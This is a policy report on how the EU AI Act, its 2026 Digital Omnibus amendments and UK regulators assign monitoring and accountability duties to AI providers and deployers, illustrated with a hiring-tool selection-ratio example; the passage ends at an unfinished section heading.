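# How the EU, the UK and Asian governments measure the outcomes of AI and hold deployers accountable

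## What does it mean to measure the outcomes of AI, and who is the deployer?

Measuring the outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what happens to people and organisations once somebody puts an AI system to use, such as who gets a job interview, whose loan application fails, or which patients a hospital treats first. Developers test their systems before release, but a test covers only the material the tester chose, and a system's effects also depend on who uses it, on whom, and for what. In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI. Several Asian governments have since passed their own laws, while the United Kingdom has relied mostly on existing law.

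This report compares the governments of the European Union, the United Kingdom, China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, India and Vietnam. It excludes the United States because the rules there come from state laws, federal agencies and voluntary agreements with companies, and this combination needs a separate study.

### Provider, deployer and affected person

Most of the vocabulary comes from the AI Act. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A company that hires a contractor to build a system and then releases it under its own brand is therefore a provider. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, as an employer, a bank, a hospital or a public agency might. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. Both definitions appear in *Article 3* in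 the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

Affected persons are the people an AI system is used on, such as applicants, borrowers and patients. *Actors*, a guide from Austria's communications regulator, RTR, leaves them off its list of actors under the Act, which includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, notes that people are often unaware that an AI system is affecting them.

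A firm can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds its own credit-scoring system and uses it on its customers. A deployer can also take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system, which is one that the AI Act puts under its strictest rules for permitted uses because of its purpose or the product it is part of. Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

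A deployer can easily become a provider by accident in that last way. Suppose an employer buys a chatbot built on a general-purpose AI model (one, such as a large language model, that can do many different tasks and be built into many systems) and uses it to rank CVs. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, so the employer would normally become a provider. The chatbot's original provider must then help by handing over technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. It doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a cautious provider has good reason to specify this.

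South Korea divides the roles differently and has its own category of high-impact AI, meaning AI in listed areas where it can greatly affect life, safety or basic rights. UK data protection law assigns roles according to who controls personal data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited makers of recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reported that several had wrongly described themselves as "processors", firms that only handle data on a client's instructions. Some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters who bought their tools.

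### A hiring tool in numbers

Take an employer that buys a CV-screening tool. In testing, the tool agreed with human recruiters on 94% of CVs. In use, it shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women. (These are invented figures.) The selection rate is 20% for men and 14% for women, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the selection ratio:

0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 0.70

A woman who applies is 70% as likely as a man to reach the shortlist. Here is one way the tool could produce this gap despite scoring 94% on its test, assuming that the test used 1,000 CVs from each sex and that recruiters treated the two groups alike.

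| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| CVs in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recruiters shortlisted | 200 | 200 |
| Tool rejected, though recruiters had shortlisted | 30 | 60 |
| Tool shortlisted, though recruiters had rejected | 30 | 0 |
| Tool shortlisted in total | 200 | 140 |
| Agreement with recruiters | 94% | 94% |

The tool disagreed with the recruiters 60 times for each sex, so even a separate agreement score for women would have looked fine. But its mistakes among the men cancelled out, while those among the women all went in the same direction. An agreement score counts wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances the same way. Given these recruiters' decisions, 94% agreement overall could mean no gap between the sexes or, if every disagreement were a rejected woman, a ratio as low as 0.40.

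The same result could arise more simply if the recruiters in the test had themselves shortlisted 200 men and 140 women. A tool that copied them perfectly would then have scored 100% and reproduced the gap.

Outcomes also depend on how the employer uses the tool. In 2024 the ICO reported that the makers of the tools it audited had designed them to support human recruiters rather than decide alone. Three barristers at Cloisters, a London chambers, questioned this in *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, because some of the tools appeared to reject large numbers of people automatically. Later evidence supports the barristers. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, drew on conversations with over 30 employers and found that many of those automating recruitment were likely relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement.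 The employers had volunteered, so the finding does not show how common this is among employers generally. Still, a score for how often a tool agrees with recruiters does not measure what happens when recruiters are no longer involved.

A better test would have compared selection rates between groups, as many of the providers that the ICO audited did. They commonly used the "four-fifths rule", under which each group's rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The test above would have failed this rule, because the shortlist included 140 women and at least 160 were needed to pass. But even this comparison would have covered only the test CVs, not the people who later applied. One firm in the audits had its tool checked for such gaps only on artificial data.

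### Who holds the data

Computing the ratio requires a record of every applicant, including the rejected ones, with the applicant's sex and the tool's decision. Explaining it also requires details of the vacancy, the applicants' qualifications and what the recruiters did next. The employer holds most of this information, while the applicant has only a rejection email. The provider has the test data and knows how the tool works, but may never see a real shortlist.

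Even the employer may be unable to check for sex bias, because it never asked applicants for their sex. Several providers in the ICO's audits guessed people's sex and ethnicity, often from their names. The ICO judged such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias, and they also reduce people to a few broad groups. It suggested giving candidates an optional survey after the recruitment process, though the people who answer may differ from those who do not.

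Ethnicity and disability are harder still, because European data protection law restricts the processing of such sensitive data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, loosened this restriction when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. Deployers may now process sensitive data where that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The new article does not require deployers to look for bias.

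This split in the evidence complicates arguments about blame. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot risks. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. That is surely right for a hidden defect in a model. It is harder to apply in the hiring example, because the employer is the only one who can see that the tool needs repair but must rely on the provider to repair it.

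### What a ratio of 0.70 proves

A ratio of 0.70 does not prove unlawful discrimination, nor does a ratio of 0.85 rule it out. The four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.80, comes from the United States, and the barristers at Cloisters point out that UK law does not define or measure equality in this way. Under section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, headed *Indirect discrimination*, a practice applied to everyone is unlawful if it puts women, including the woman bringing the claim, at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. According to *Role of statistics and other data* in the Handbook on European non-discrimination law, European courts do not appear to have fixed a strict statistical threshold either, although the EU's Court of Justice does look for a substantial difference.

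The ratio may also be low because men and women applied for different vacancies. For example, a tool might shortlist 30% of applicants for one vacancy and 10% for another, with identical rates for men and women in each. If 1,000 men apply, 500 for each vacancy, 200 of them are shortlisted. If 1,000 women apply, 200 for the first and 800 for the second, 140 are shortlisted, and the overall ratio is 0.70.

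Luck is a weaker explanation for this gap, because a gap this wide among 2,000 applicants would appear less than once in a thousand times if men and women had equal chances. The same ratio from 10 of 50 men and 7 of 50 women could easily be due to chance, which is a difficulty for small employers.

A claimant can use the ratio to begin a case that the employer must then answer. Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), on equal treatment of men and women at work, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The Cloisters barristers write that employers in the UK are liable even where a third party's tool created the discrimination. However, the employer holds the facts that the claimant needs to establish first.

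### Five activities that people confuse

The 94% came from a capability evaluation, a test of what a model or system can do, run under controlled conditions. Such tests are only as demanding as the people who set them. The makers of recruitment tools tended to choose their own pass marks, the ICO found. One had launched without a formal accuracy test at all, content that its tool was "at least better than random". (That tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could correct.)

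A conformity assessment instead checks whether the system meets a list of legal requirements. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's requirements include data quality, documentation and human oversight. Providers that follow a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, are presumed to comply. The CV tool's provider would have to examine its data for likely bias before the first real applicant sent in a CV.

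Providers must keep collecting and reviewing data on how a system performs after sale to spot when it needs correcting, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Deployers of high-risk systems have a lighter duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions, warn the provider and the authorities of risks, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed these deployer duties for hiring tools until 2 December 2027. Even an employer that follows the instructions and keeps every log could still not know the ratio between men's and women's selection rates, if the instructions don't mention selection rates and the logs don't record applicants' sex.

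Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing a problem. A serious incident under the Act is an event or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory hiring tool might well cause such a breach. But to each of the 860 rejected women, the result looks like an ordinary rejection, because most applicants don't get an interview, and only someone who has added up the results can see the pattern.

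Outcome measurement is that adding up, and it is more useful with a comparison. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025 for officials who use AI in public services, covers whether, how much and why an intervention changed anything, which it distinguishes from testing a system against technical benchmarks. The 0.70 ratio alone cannot show what the tool changed. If recruiters working without the tool had shortlisted 200 men and 120 women per 1,000, their ratio was 0.60 and the tool narrowed the gap. If they had shortlisted 200 men and 190 women, their ratio was 0.95 and the tool widened it considerably.

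The most reliable way to measure the tool's effect is to assign applications at random either to the tool or to recruiters working as before, and then compare the shortlists. Where that is impractical or unfair, an evaluator can compare offices that adopted the tool early with offices that adopted it late, measuring both groups before and after the early offices adopted it. Either way, someone has to record the old process before the tool replaces it. According to the guidance, few evaluations of this kind exist for AI.

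### Regulators, standards bodies and safety institutes

Of these institutions, only regulators can normally compel a company to act. In the EU, market surveillance authorities check products already on the market and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and certain systems built on them, and it can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. Most employers that use a purchased hiring tool will answer to a national authority rather than the AI Office. Regulators also do a good deal with companies' consent. The ICO's recruitment audits were voluntary, and the companies accepted 97% of its 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part.

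Standards bodies write technical specifications, including methods of measurement, but cannot make anyone use them. Their influence, which can be considerable, comes from laws that reward compliance with the standards. In the Digital Omnibus, EU legislators cited late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

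AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test AI models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate. They generally depend on developers for access, and they cannot order a deployer to open its records. An institute might closely examine the language model underneath the CV tool, but it would have no right to see the employer's records of which 340 applicants made the shortlist and which 1,660 did not.

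## What must providers and deployers of high-risk systems monitor under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act's monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, so a provider must first determine whether its system is high-risk. Most AI systems are not subject to these duties. The European Commission cites an estimate, made while the law was being prepared, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all.

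### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One is based on product safety law. It applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Products covered by these laws include medical devices, lifts and toys. Software that looks for tumours in hospital scans would normally qualify as high-risk.

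The other way a system can be high-risk is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice. The CV-screening tool described earlier is high-risk because of this list.

Providers can exempt a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules if they show that it poses no significant risk of harm and that it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, spots departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. They must document their reasoning before release and register the system. The exemption is never available for profiling, which in EU data protection law means automatically evaluating someone from their personal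 data. Software that converts CVs into a common format might therefore qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect, and that the product route covers more systems than businesses may have assumed.

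EU legislators narrowed the AI Act's direct coverage of AI in products when they passed the Digital Omnibus in June 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the law, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, which covers products such as cars and aircraft. The Act's monitoring articles do not apply directly to products in that section, so the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

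### Logs and the monitoring plan

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and support later monitoring. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide which events are relevant, so the makers of a hiring tool could log each CV's score but leave out the recruiter's decision.

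An employer controls the logs if it runs the tool on its own servers, but may have none to keep if it uses the provider's website. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also rather short for an employer that recruits graduates once a year, because it could delete one year's logs before the next year's applicants arrive.

*Article 72* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on an AI system's performance for as long as it is in use and, where relevant, study how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation that regulators can inspect. A manufacturer that already monitors its products under, for example, medical device law may add the AI elements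 to its existing plan.

The declared purpose of this monitoring is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, which is narrower than finding out how the system affects people. Article 9 brings in outcomes by requiring providers to use the monitoring data to look for new risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But a provider could still write a respectable plan that covers error rates, software failures and security without tracking how many women a hiring system shortlists.

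### What deployers must watch

Besides following the instructions and keeping logs, deployers must under Article 26 assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must support them. Deployers that control the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. If an Annex III system helps make decisions about people, the deployer must also tell those people, such as job applicants, that it is being used.

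If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must warn the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

These warnings depend on what the employer already knows, which creates a bad incentive not to measure outcomes. An employer that never calculates its selection ratio has little to report. If it does calculate the ratio and gets 0.70, it may have to report the result, suspend a tool it has paid for and give useful evidence to anyone who sues.

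Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on them, even if those rules don't lead anyone to compare rejected borrowers by sex or ethnicity.

Even the simple duties may be hard to meet. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover particular AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. This is a plausible claim, but it is based on a practitioner's impression rather than a survey.

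### When deployers send nothing

The monitoring rules are weakest on what deployers must tell providers. Article 72 requires providers to collect data, but this data "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". Neither article clearly requires an employer, for example, to regularly send its provider figures on who was shortlisted.

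Data from only some deployers can mislead a provider. Imagine that 40 employers use the CV tool, each with the same number of applicants, half of them women, and that the tool shortlists 20% of the men at every employer. It shortlists 18% of the women at eight careful employers, which send the provider their figures, and 13% at the other 32, which don't. The provider calculates a selection ratio of 0.90 and sees no problem, but the ratio across all 40 employers is 0.70.

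A provider that hosts the tool on its own servers can read the logs without asking for a copy, if data protection law and its contracts allow it. It would see the scores, but probably not the applicants' sex or who got an interview.

The instructions for use are a better tool, because deployers must follow them and base their monitoring on them. If the instructions tell employers to calculate selection rates every month, doing so is close to a legal duty. An instruction to send the results back to the provider is less clearly binding, since that is arguably not part of using the system. The provider can remove the doubt by requiring it in the contract, but a small software company may not want to enforce that term against its largest customer, particularly if a competitor asks for no data.

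Failing that, the provider can use "other sources", such as collecting complaints, interviewing recruiters, or running the tool again on a new set of CVs. Running the tool again would be another capability evaluation, though, with all the limits of the original test.

The law also restricts what a willing employer may share. Under the Digital Omnibus, a deployer that uses specially protected data, such as ethnicity or disability, to look for bias may not pass that data to anyone else. The employer could presumably send totals that identify nobody, and these would be enough to calculate a ratio if the groups were large. Data on sex is not specially protected, so the ordinary data protection rules apply.

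A provider that asked for data, recorded the refusals and made sensible use of what it could get would probably have complied with Article 72. An employer that followed instructions that didn't mention the ratio would probably have complied with Article 26. Both could comply fully without anyone knowing the ratio. A market surveillance authority could fill this gap by asking the employer for its records, because deployers must cooperate with the authorities, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

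### Impact assessments and explanations

The European Commission's *Article 27* also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using an Annex III system. The assessment must describe how, how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. Deployers must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

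Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. A city council that screens CVs with AI must therefore carry out an assessment, while a supermarket chain that uses the same tool on many more applicants need not. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a legal article on public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny. It describes the duties on providers as fully harmonised, which would leave states little room to add to them.

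The Digital Omnibus reduced the paperwork for fundamental rights impact assessments by letting deployers copy or cross-reference relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. This is sensible, but a fundamental rights impact assessment is still a forecast. The council must say what it would do if the tool turned out to disadvantage women, but it does not have to count how many women the tool rejects.

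Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer after a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, again with an exception for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Data protection law gives people a similar right for fully automated decisions.

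An explanation under Article 86 may be valuable to the rejected applicant, who might learn that the tool marked her down for a gap in her employment and that no recruiter read her CV. But the article gives her no right to learn how the tool treated everyone else, and without that information she can't tell whether women in general are losing interviews because of employment gaps.

### The new timetable

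None of the deployer duties in Articles 26 and 27 applies yet. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which postpones the high-risk rules. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, did so on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

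| | Original AI Act | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Template for the provider's monitoring plan | Binding, due by 2 February 2026 | Voluntary, due by 2 September 2027 |
| Cut-off for treating a system as already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
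| Deadline for existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The change to the template could matter a good deal for measurement. Under the original Act, the Commission had to set a template for monitoring plans in a binding legal act. It must now publish guidance with a template that providers don't have to use. According to the recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons, this lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. But two makers of hiring tools may report different things in different ways, and a regulator would then struggle to compare them. Providers of Annex III systems will also have only three months between the deadline for the guidance and the start of their main duties.

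### Systems already on the market

The most lasting effect of the delay may come from Article 111. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the rules for its category apply, the Act applies to its operators, both providers and deployers, only once someone significantly changes its design. The bans on prohibited practices apply regardless. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but tools that private employers use have no such deadline.

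The exemption covers a whole type and model. According to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully placed one unit on the market before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same design without additional obligations. If a company released its CV tool in November 2027 and sold it to new employers in 2029, it could have no post-market monitoring duties under the Act, and the employers would have no duties under Article 26.

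The Digital Omnibus gave providers of Annex III systems sixteen more months to prepare. Because it moved the cut-off along with the start date, it also exempted the systems they release during those months, potentially for as long as the designs stay the same. For AI in Annex I products, the cut-off moved by two years.

This rewards providers for releasing a system early and then not changing its design. A provider that redesigns an old tool to remove a bias could become subject to the whole Act. How often this happens will depend on how regulators treat software that changes every few weeks. The recitals refer to "any significant change" to the design, which leaves open whether retraining a model on new data counts. Most commercial AI products change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for many years, but their providers will have an incentive to describe each change as small.

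### Do the monitoring duties already apply?

The Digital Omnibus also left it unclear when the monitoring and reporting duties start. It amended Article 113 to postpone Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 113 does not postpone Article 72 on monitoring or Article 73 on reporting serious incidents, which are in Chapter IX, so both appear to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

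Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, follows the literal text. It records both articles as applying since that date to providers of AI in products under Section A of Annex I, and describes the duty as brought forward. The original Act had postponed the product route "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" to August 2027, a phrase broad enough to include monitoring, whereas the new wording names only the three sections of Chapter III. Read literally, the new law starts manufacturers' monitoring duties a year earlier, although it was meant to give them an extra year. For Annex III systems, the two articles were already due to apply from August 2026, and the same reading would leave that date unchanged.

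Articles 72 and 73 cover high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines what a high-risk system is, does not apply yet. Anyone can still read Article 6 to see which systems it means. That works fairly well for incident reports, since a death can be recognised as an incident whatever requirements the system had to meet. It works badly for monitoring, because Article 72 requires data that lets the provider evaluate continuing compliance with the technical requirements in Section 2, which are not in force. The monitoring plan also belongs in technical documentation that providers do not yet have to write.

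Other parts of the Digital Omnibus suggest that monitoring was meant to start at the same time as the other high-risk rules. The Omnibus gave the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, which would be a strange date if providers had needed a plan since August 2026. It also calls for requirements matching Articles 72 and 73 to apply to machinery by August 2028, to keep them in step with the other high-risk rules.

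The best argument against the literal reading is Article 111. Every hiring tool on the market today reached it before 2 December 2027, so the Act applies to the tool's operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Nobody can therefore owe post-market monitoring on such a tool before then.

Even this argument is weak, because Article 111, taken literally, would also free existing high-risk systems from the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Yet *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, from the law firm White & Case, advises that the postponement is limited to Chapter III and leaves other duties for high-risk systems in place, notably transparency. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, from the law firm Reed Smith, lists the rules that became enforceable in August as those on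 prohibited practices, general-purpose models, transparency and AI literacy, and omits post-market monitoring.

Articles 72 and 73 probably do not bind anyone yet, though only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is also in Chapter IX and raises the same question, so a rejected applicant who demanded an explanation under the AI Act today would have a weak case. The answer matters little to makers of medical devices, because device law already requires them to monitor their products after sale. It matters more to a company that sells hiring software, but a regulator that wanted to penalise the company now would have to show that the software is high-risk under a classification rule that does not yet apply.

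### The argument over the delay

The case for waiting is mostly practical. In its proposal, the European Commission said that national authorities and assessment bodies were late and that standards and guidance were missing. Without an agreed way to measure accuracy, a provider cannot easily prove that its system is accurate enough, and it may have to redo expensive work once a method is agreed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had still not designated their authorities a year after the August 2025 deadline.

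The Commission wanted to tie the start of the rules to the readiness of standards, with the current dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty but relies on the standards being ready in time. Only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

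*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the changes to it are "more cosmetic than real" and merely buy time. The changes do leave the substance of the duties largely intact. A provider of a new hiring tool will face nearly the same list of duties in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026, and White & Case likewise tells clients that the extension does not materially reduce the work.

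*EU Omnibus Delay Reshapes Regulatory Compliance Timeline*, a post by the certification company AI CERTs, reports that consumer groups warned the pause could weaken safeguards in sensitive areas. They have a good case on monitoring. Missing standards are a decent reason to postpone technical requirements such as accuracy, but a poor reason to postpone telling applicants that a tool is screening them or keeping logs for six months, since neither needs a European standard. Legislators could have let these simpler duties begin on time and learned about the systems in use before the harder rules arrived. Even that would have been awkward for employers, because the guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft and providers did not yet have to supply proper instructions for use. But a delay of a few months, rather than the sixteen the Digital Omnibus gave them, would have dealt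 with much of that.

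## Who enforces the EU rules, and how are general-purpose models supervised?

National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems and most of the organisations that use them. The AI Office in Brussels enforces it against the developers of general-purpose models. Both began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Because the high-risk rules don't apply yet, enforcement so far has mostly concerned a few dozen model developers rather than the banks, employers and hospitals that use their products.

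### How the Digital Omnibus moved the line

Under the original Act, the AI Office supervised an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. A company that put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another could fall outside that wording. The European Union's Digital Omnibus closed this gap by giving the AI Office sole authority when both providers belong to the same undertaking, which in EU law means a single economic unit, even if it consists of several companies. The Omnibus also gave the Office authority over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

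Even when one group makes both the model and the system, national authorities still supervise AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also still supervise almost all deployers, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's group.

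There is a decent case for this division because a handful of developers sell the same models in all 27 member states, and 27 separate investigations of one model would waste scarce expertise. But the people who can examine a model work in a different office from those who can ask for a deployer's records.

Even within the Commission, officials may use information obtained under the law on platforms to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, according to the Omnibus's recitals. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission had already used other digital laws against generative AI. In January 2026, it opened a formal investigation into the social network X over its chatbot Grok.

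### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a software company, which built it on a large AI developer's model. The software company and the developer have no corporate tie. The AI Office supervises the developer, and a national authority supervises the bank and the software company. Other arrangements lead to different supervisors.

| Who made what | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the chatbot's provider | Supervisor of the bank as deployer |
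|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer made the model, software company made the chatbot | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| AI developer made both | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| AI developer made the model, bank made the chatbot | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| Bank's own group made both | AI Office | AI Office, with an exception for high-risk financial uses | AI Office, with the same exception |

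The exception covers high-risk systems directly connected to a financial service, such as those that decide who gets a loan. The national authority that already supervises the bank's finances normally oversees these systems too.

If the bank's chatbot wrongly told some customers that they couldn't pause their mortgage payments, and did so more often when they wrote in clumsy Portuguese, the pattern would show up in the bank's chat logs. But a chatbot that only answers questions is not high-risk, so the AI Act's main requirement is that customers know they are talking to a machine. The national authority could check that, but the wrong answers would be a matter for financial and consumer law.

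If the bank used the chatbot to judge creditworthiness instead, the system would be high-risk and the bank would probably become its provider. From December 2027, the financial supervisor could demand the system's logs and documentation. This arrangement is fairly good for measuring outcomes because the supervisor already knows a lot about the bank's lending. If the supervisor could not get the information it needed about the underlying model, it could ask the AI Office to obtain it, which would have 30 days to pass on whatever it considered relevant.

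Enforcement is slower when the AI developer also made the chatbot. A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the rules must send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has up to four months to decide whether to act. The bank's customers also have to work out where to complain, because the AI Office's online tool accepts complaints only about providers the Office supervises. A customer with a complaint about the software company's chatbot has to find the national authority.

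### Countries without an authority

Some countries may have no national authority, because several member states missed the August 2025 deadline for designating one. Around the end of July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that only a limited number had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, the office meant to receive enquiries about the Act. It named eight of the 27 member states: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The last three notifications were provisional. The number of countries with an authority is probably higher, since Denmark, for example, designated its authorities by law in 2025 but is not listed.

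If a country has not designated an authority, nobody there can enforce the AI Act against a company outside the AI Office's remit, even under the rules that already apply. For example, a shop could let its chatbot pose as a human with little risk of enforcement under the Act.

The Omnibus also made equality bodies, which enforce anti-discrimination law, more dependent on market surveillance authorities. Under the original Act, an equality body could request the documents that the Act requires companies to keep, and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It must now get them through that authority. An equality body that suspects a hiring tool is rejecting women therefore needs a working authority in its country to obtain the tool's documents.

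### What developers of the largest models must do

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate other models.

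Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act covers those duties in only a few lines, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. A developer that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security must set out in advance, in a written framework, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model approaches that level. Before releasing a model, it must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks,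 and harmful manipulation. It evaluates the model for these risks, in many cases with outside evaluators. The developer then sends the AI Office a model report with the results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

After release, the developer must keep looking for signs that its assessment was wrong. The Code's suggested methods include collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, searching public forums for patterns of misuse and talking to affected groups. The developer must also give independent evaluators access to the model. The developer updates the model report when it has reason to think the risk has materially changed, and at least every six months for its most capable models. Deadlines for serious incidents are much shorter.

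This monitoring goes beyond what most deployers of high-risk systems will have to do, but it is aimed at catastrophes. It might reveal that criminals were using a model to write malware, but probably not that a bank's chatbot gives worse answers to some customers than to others, because the harm in each case is small and the evidence is in the bank's logs.

The developers also largely assess themselves. Several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected to this in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as how much computing power they used and their evaluation results. This request is sensible because the usefulness of a model report depends on how well the AI Office can notice what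 is missing from it.

### Who signed the Code

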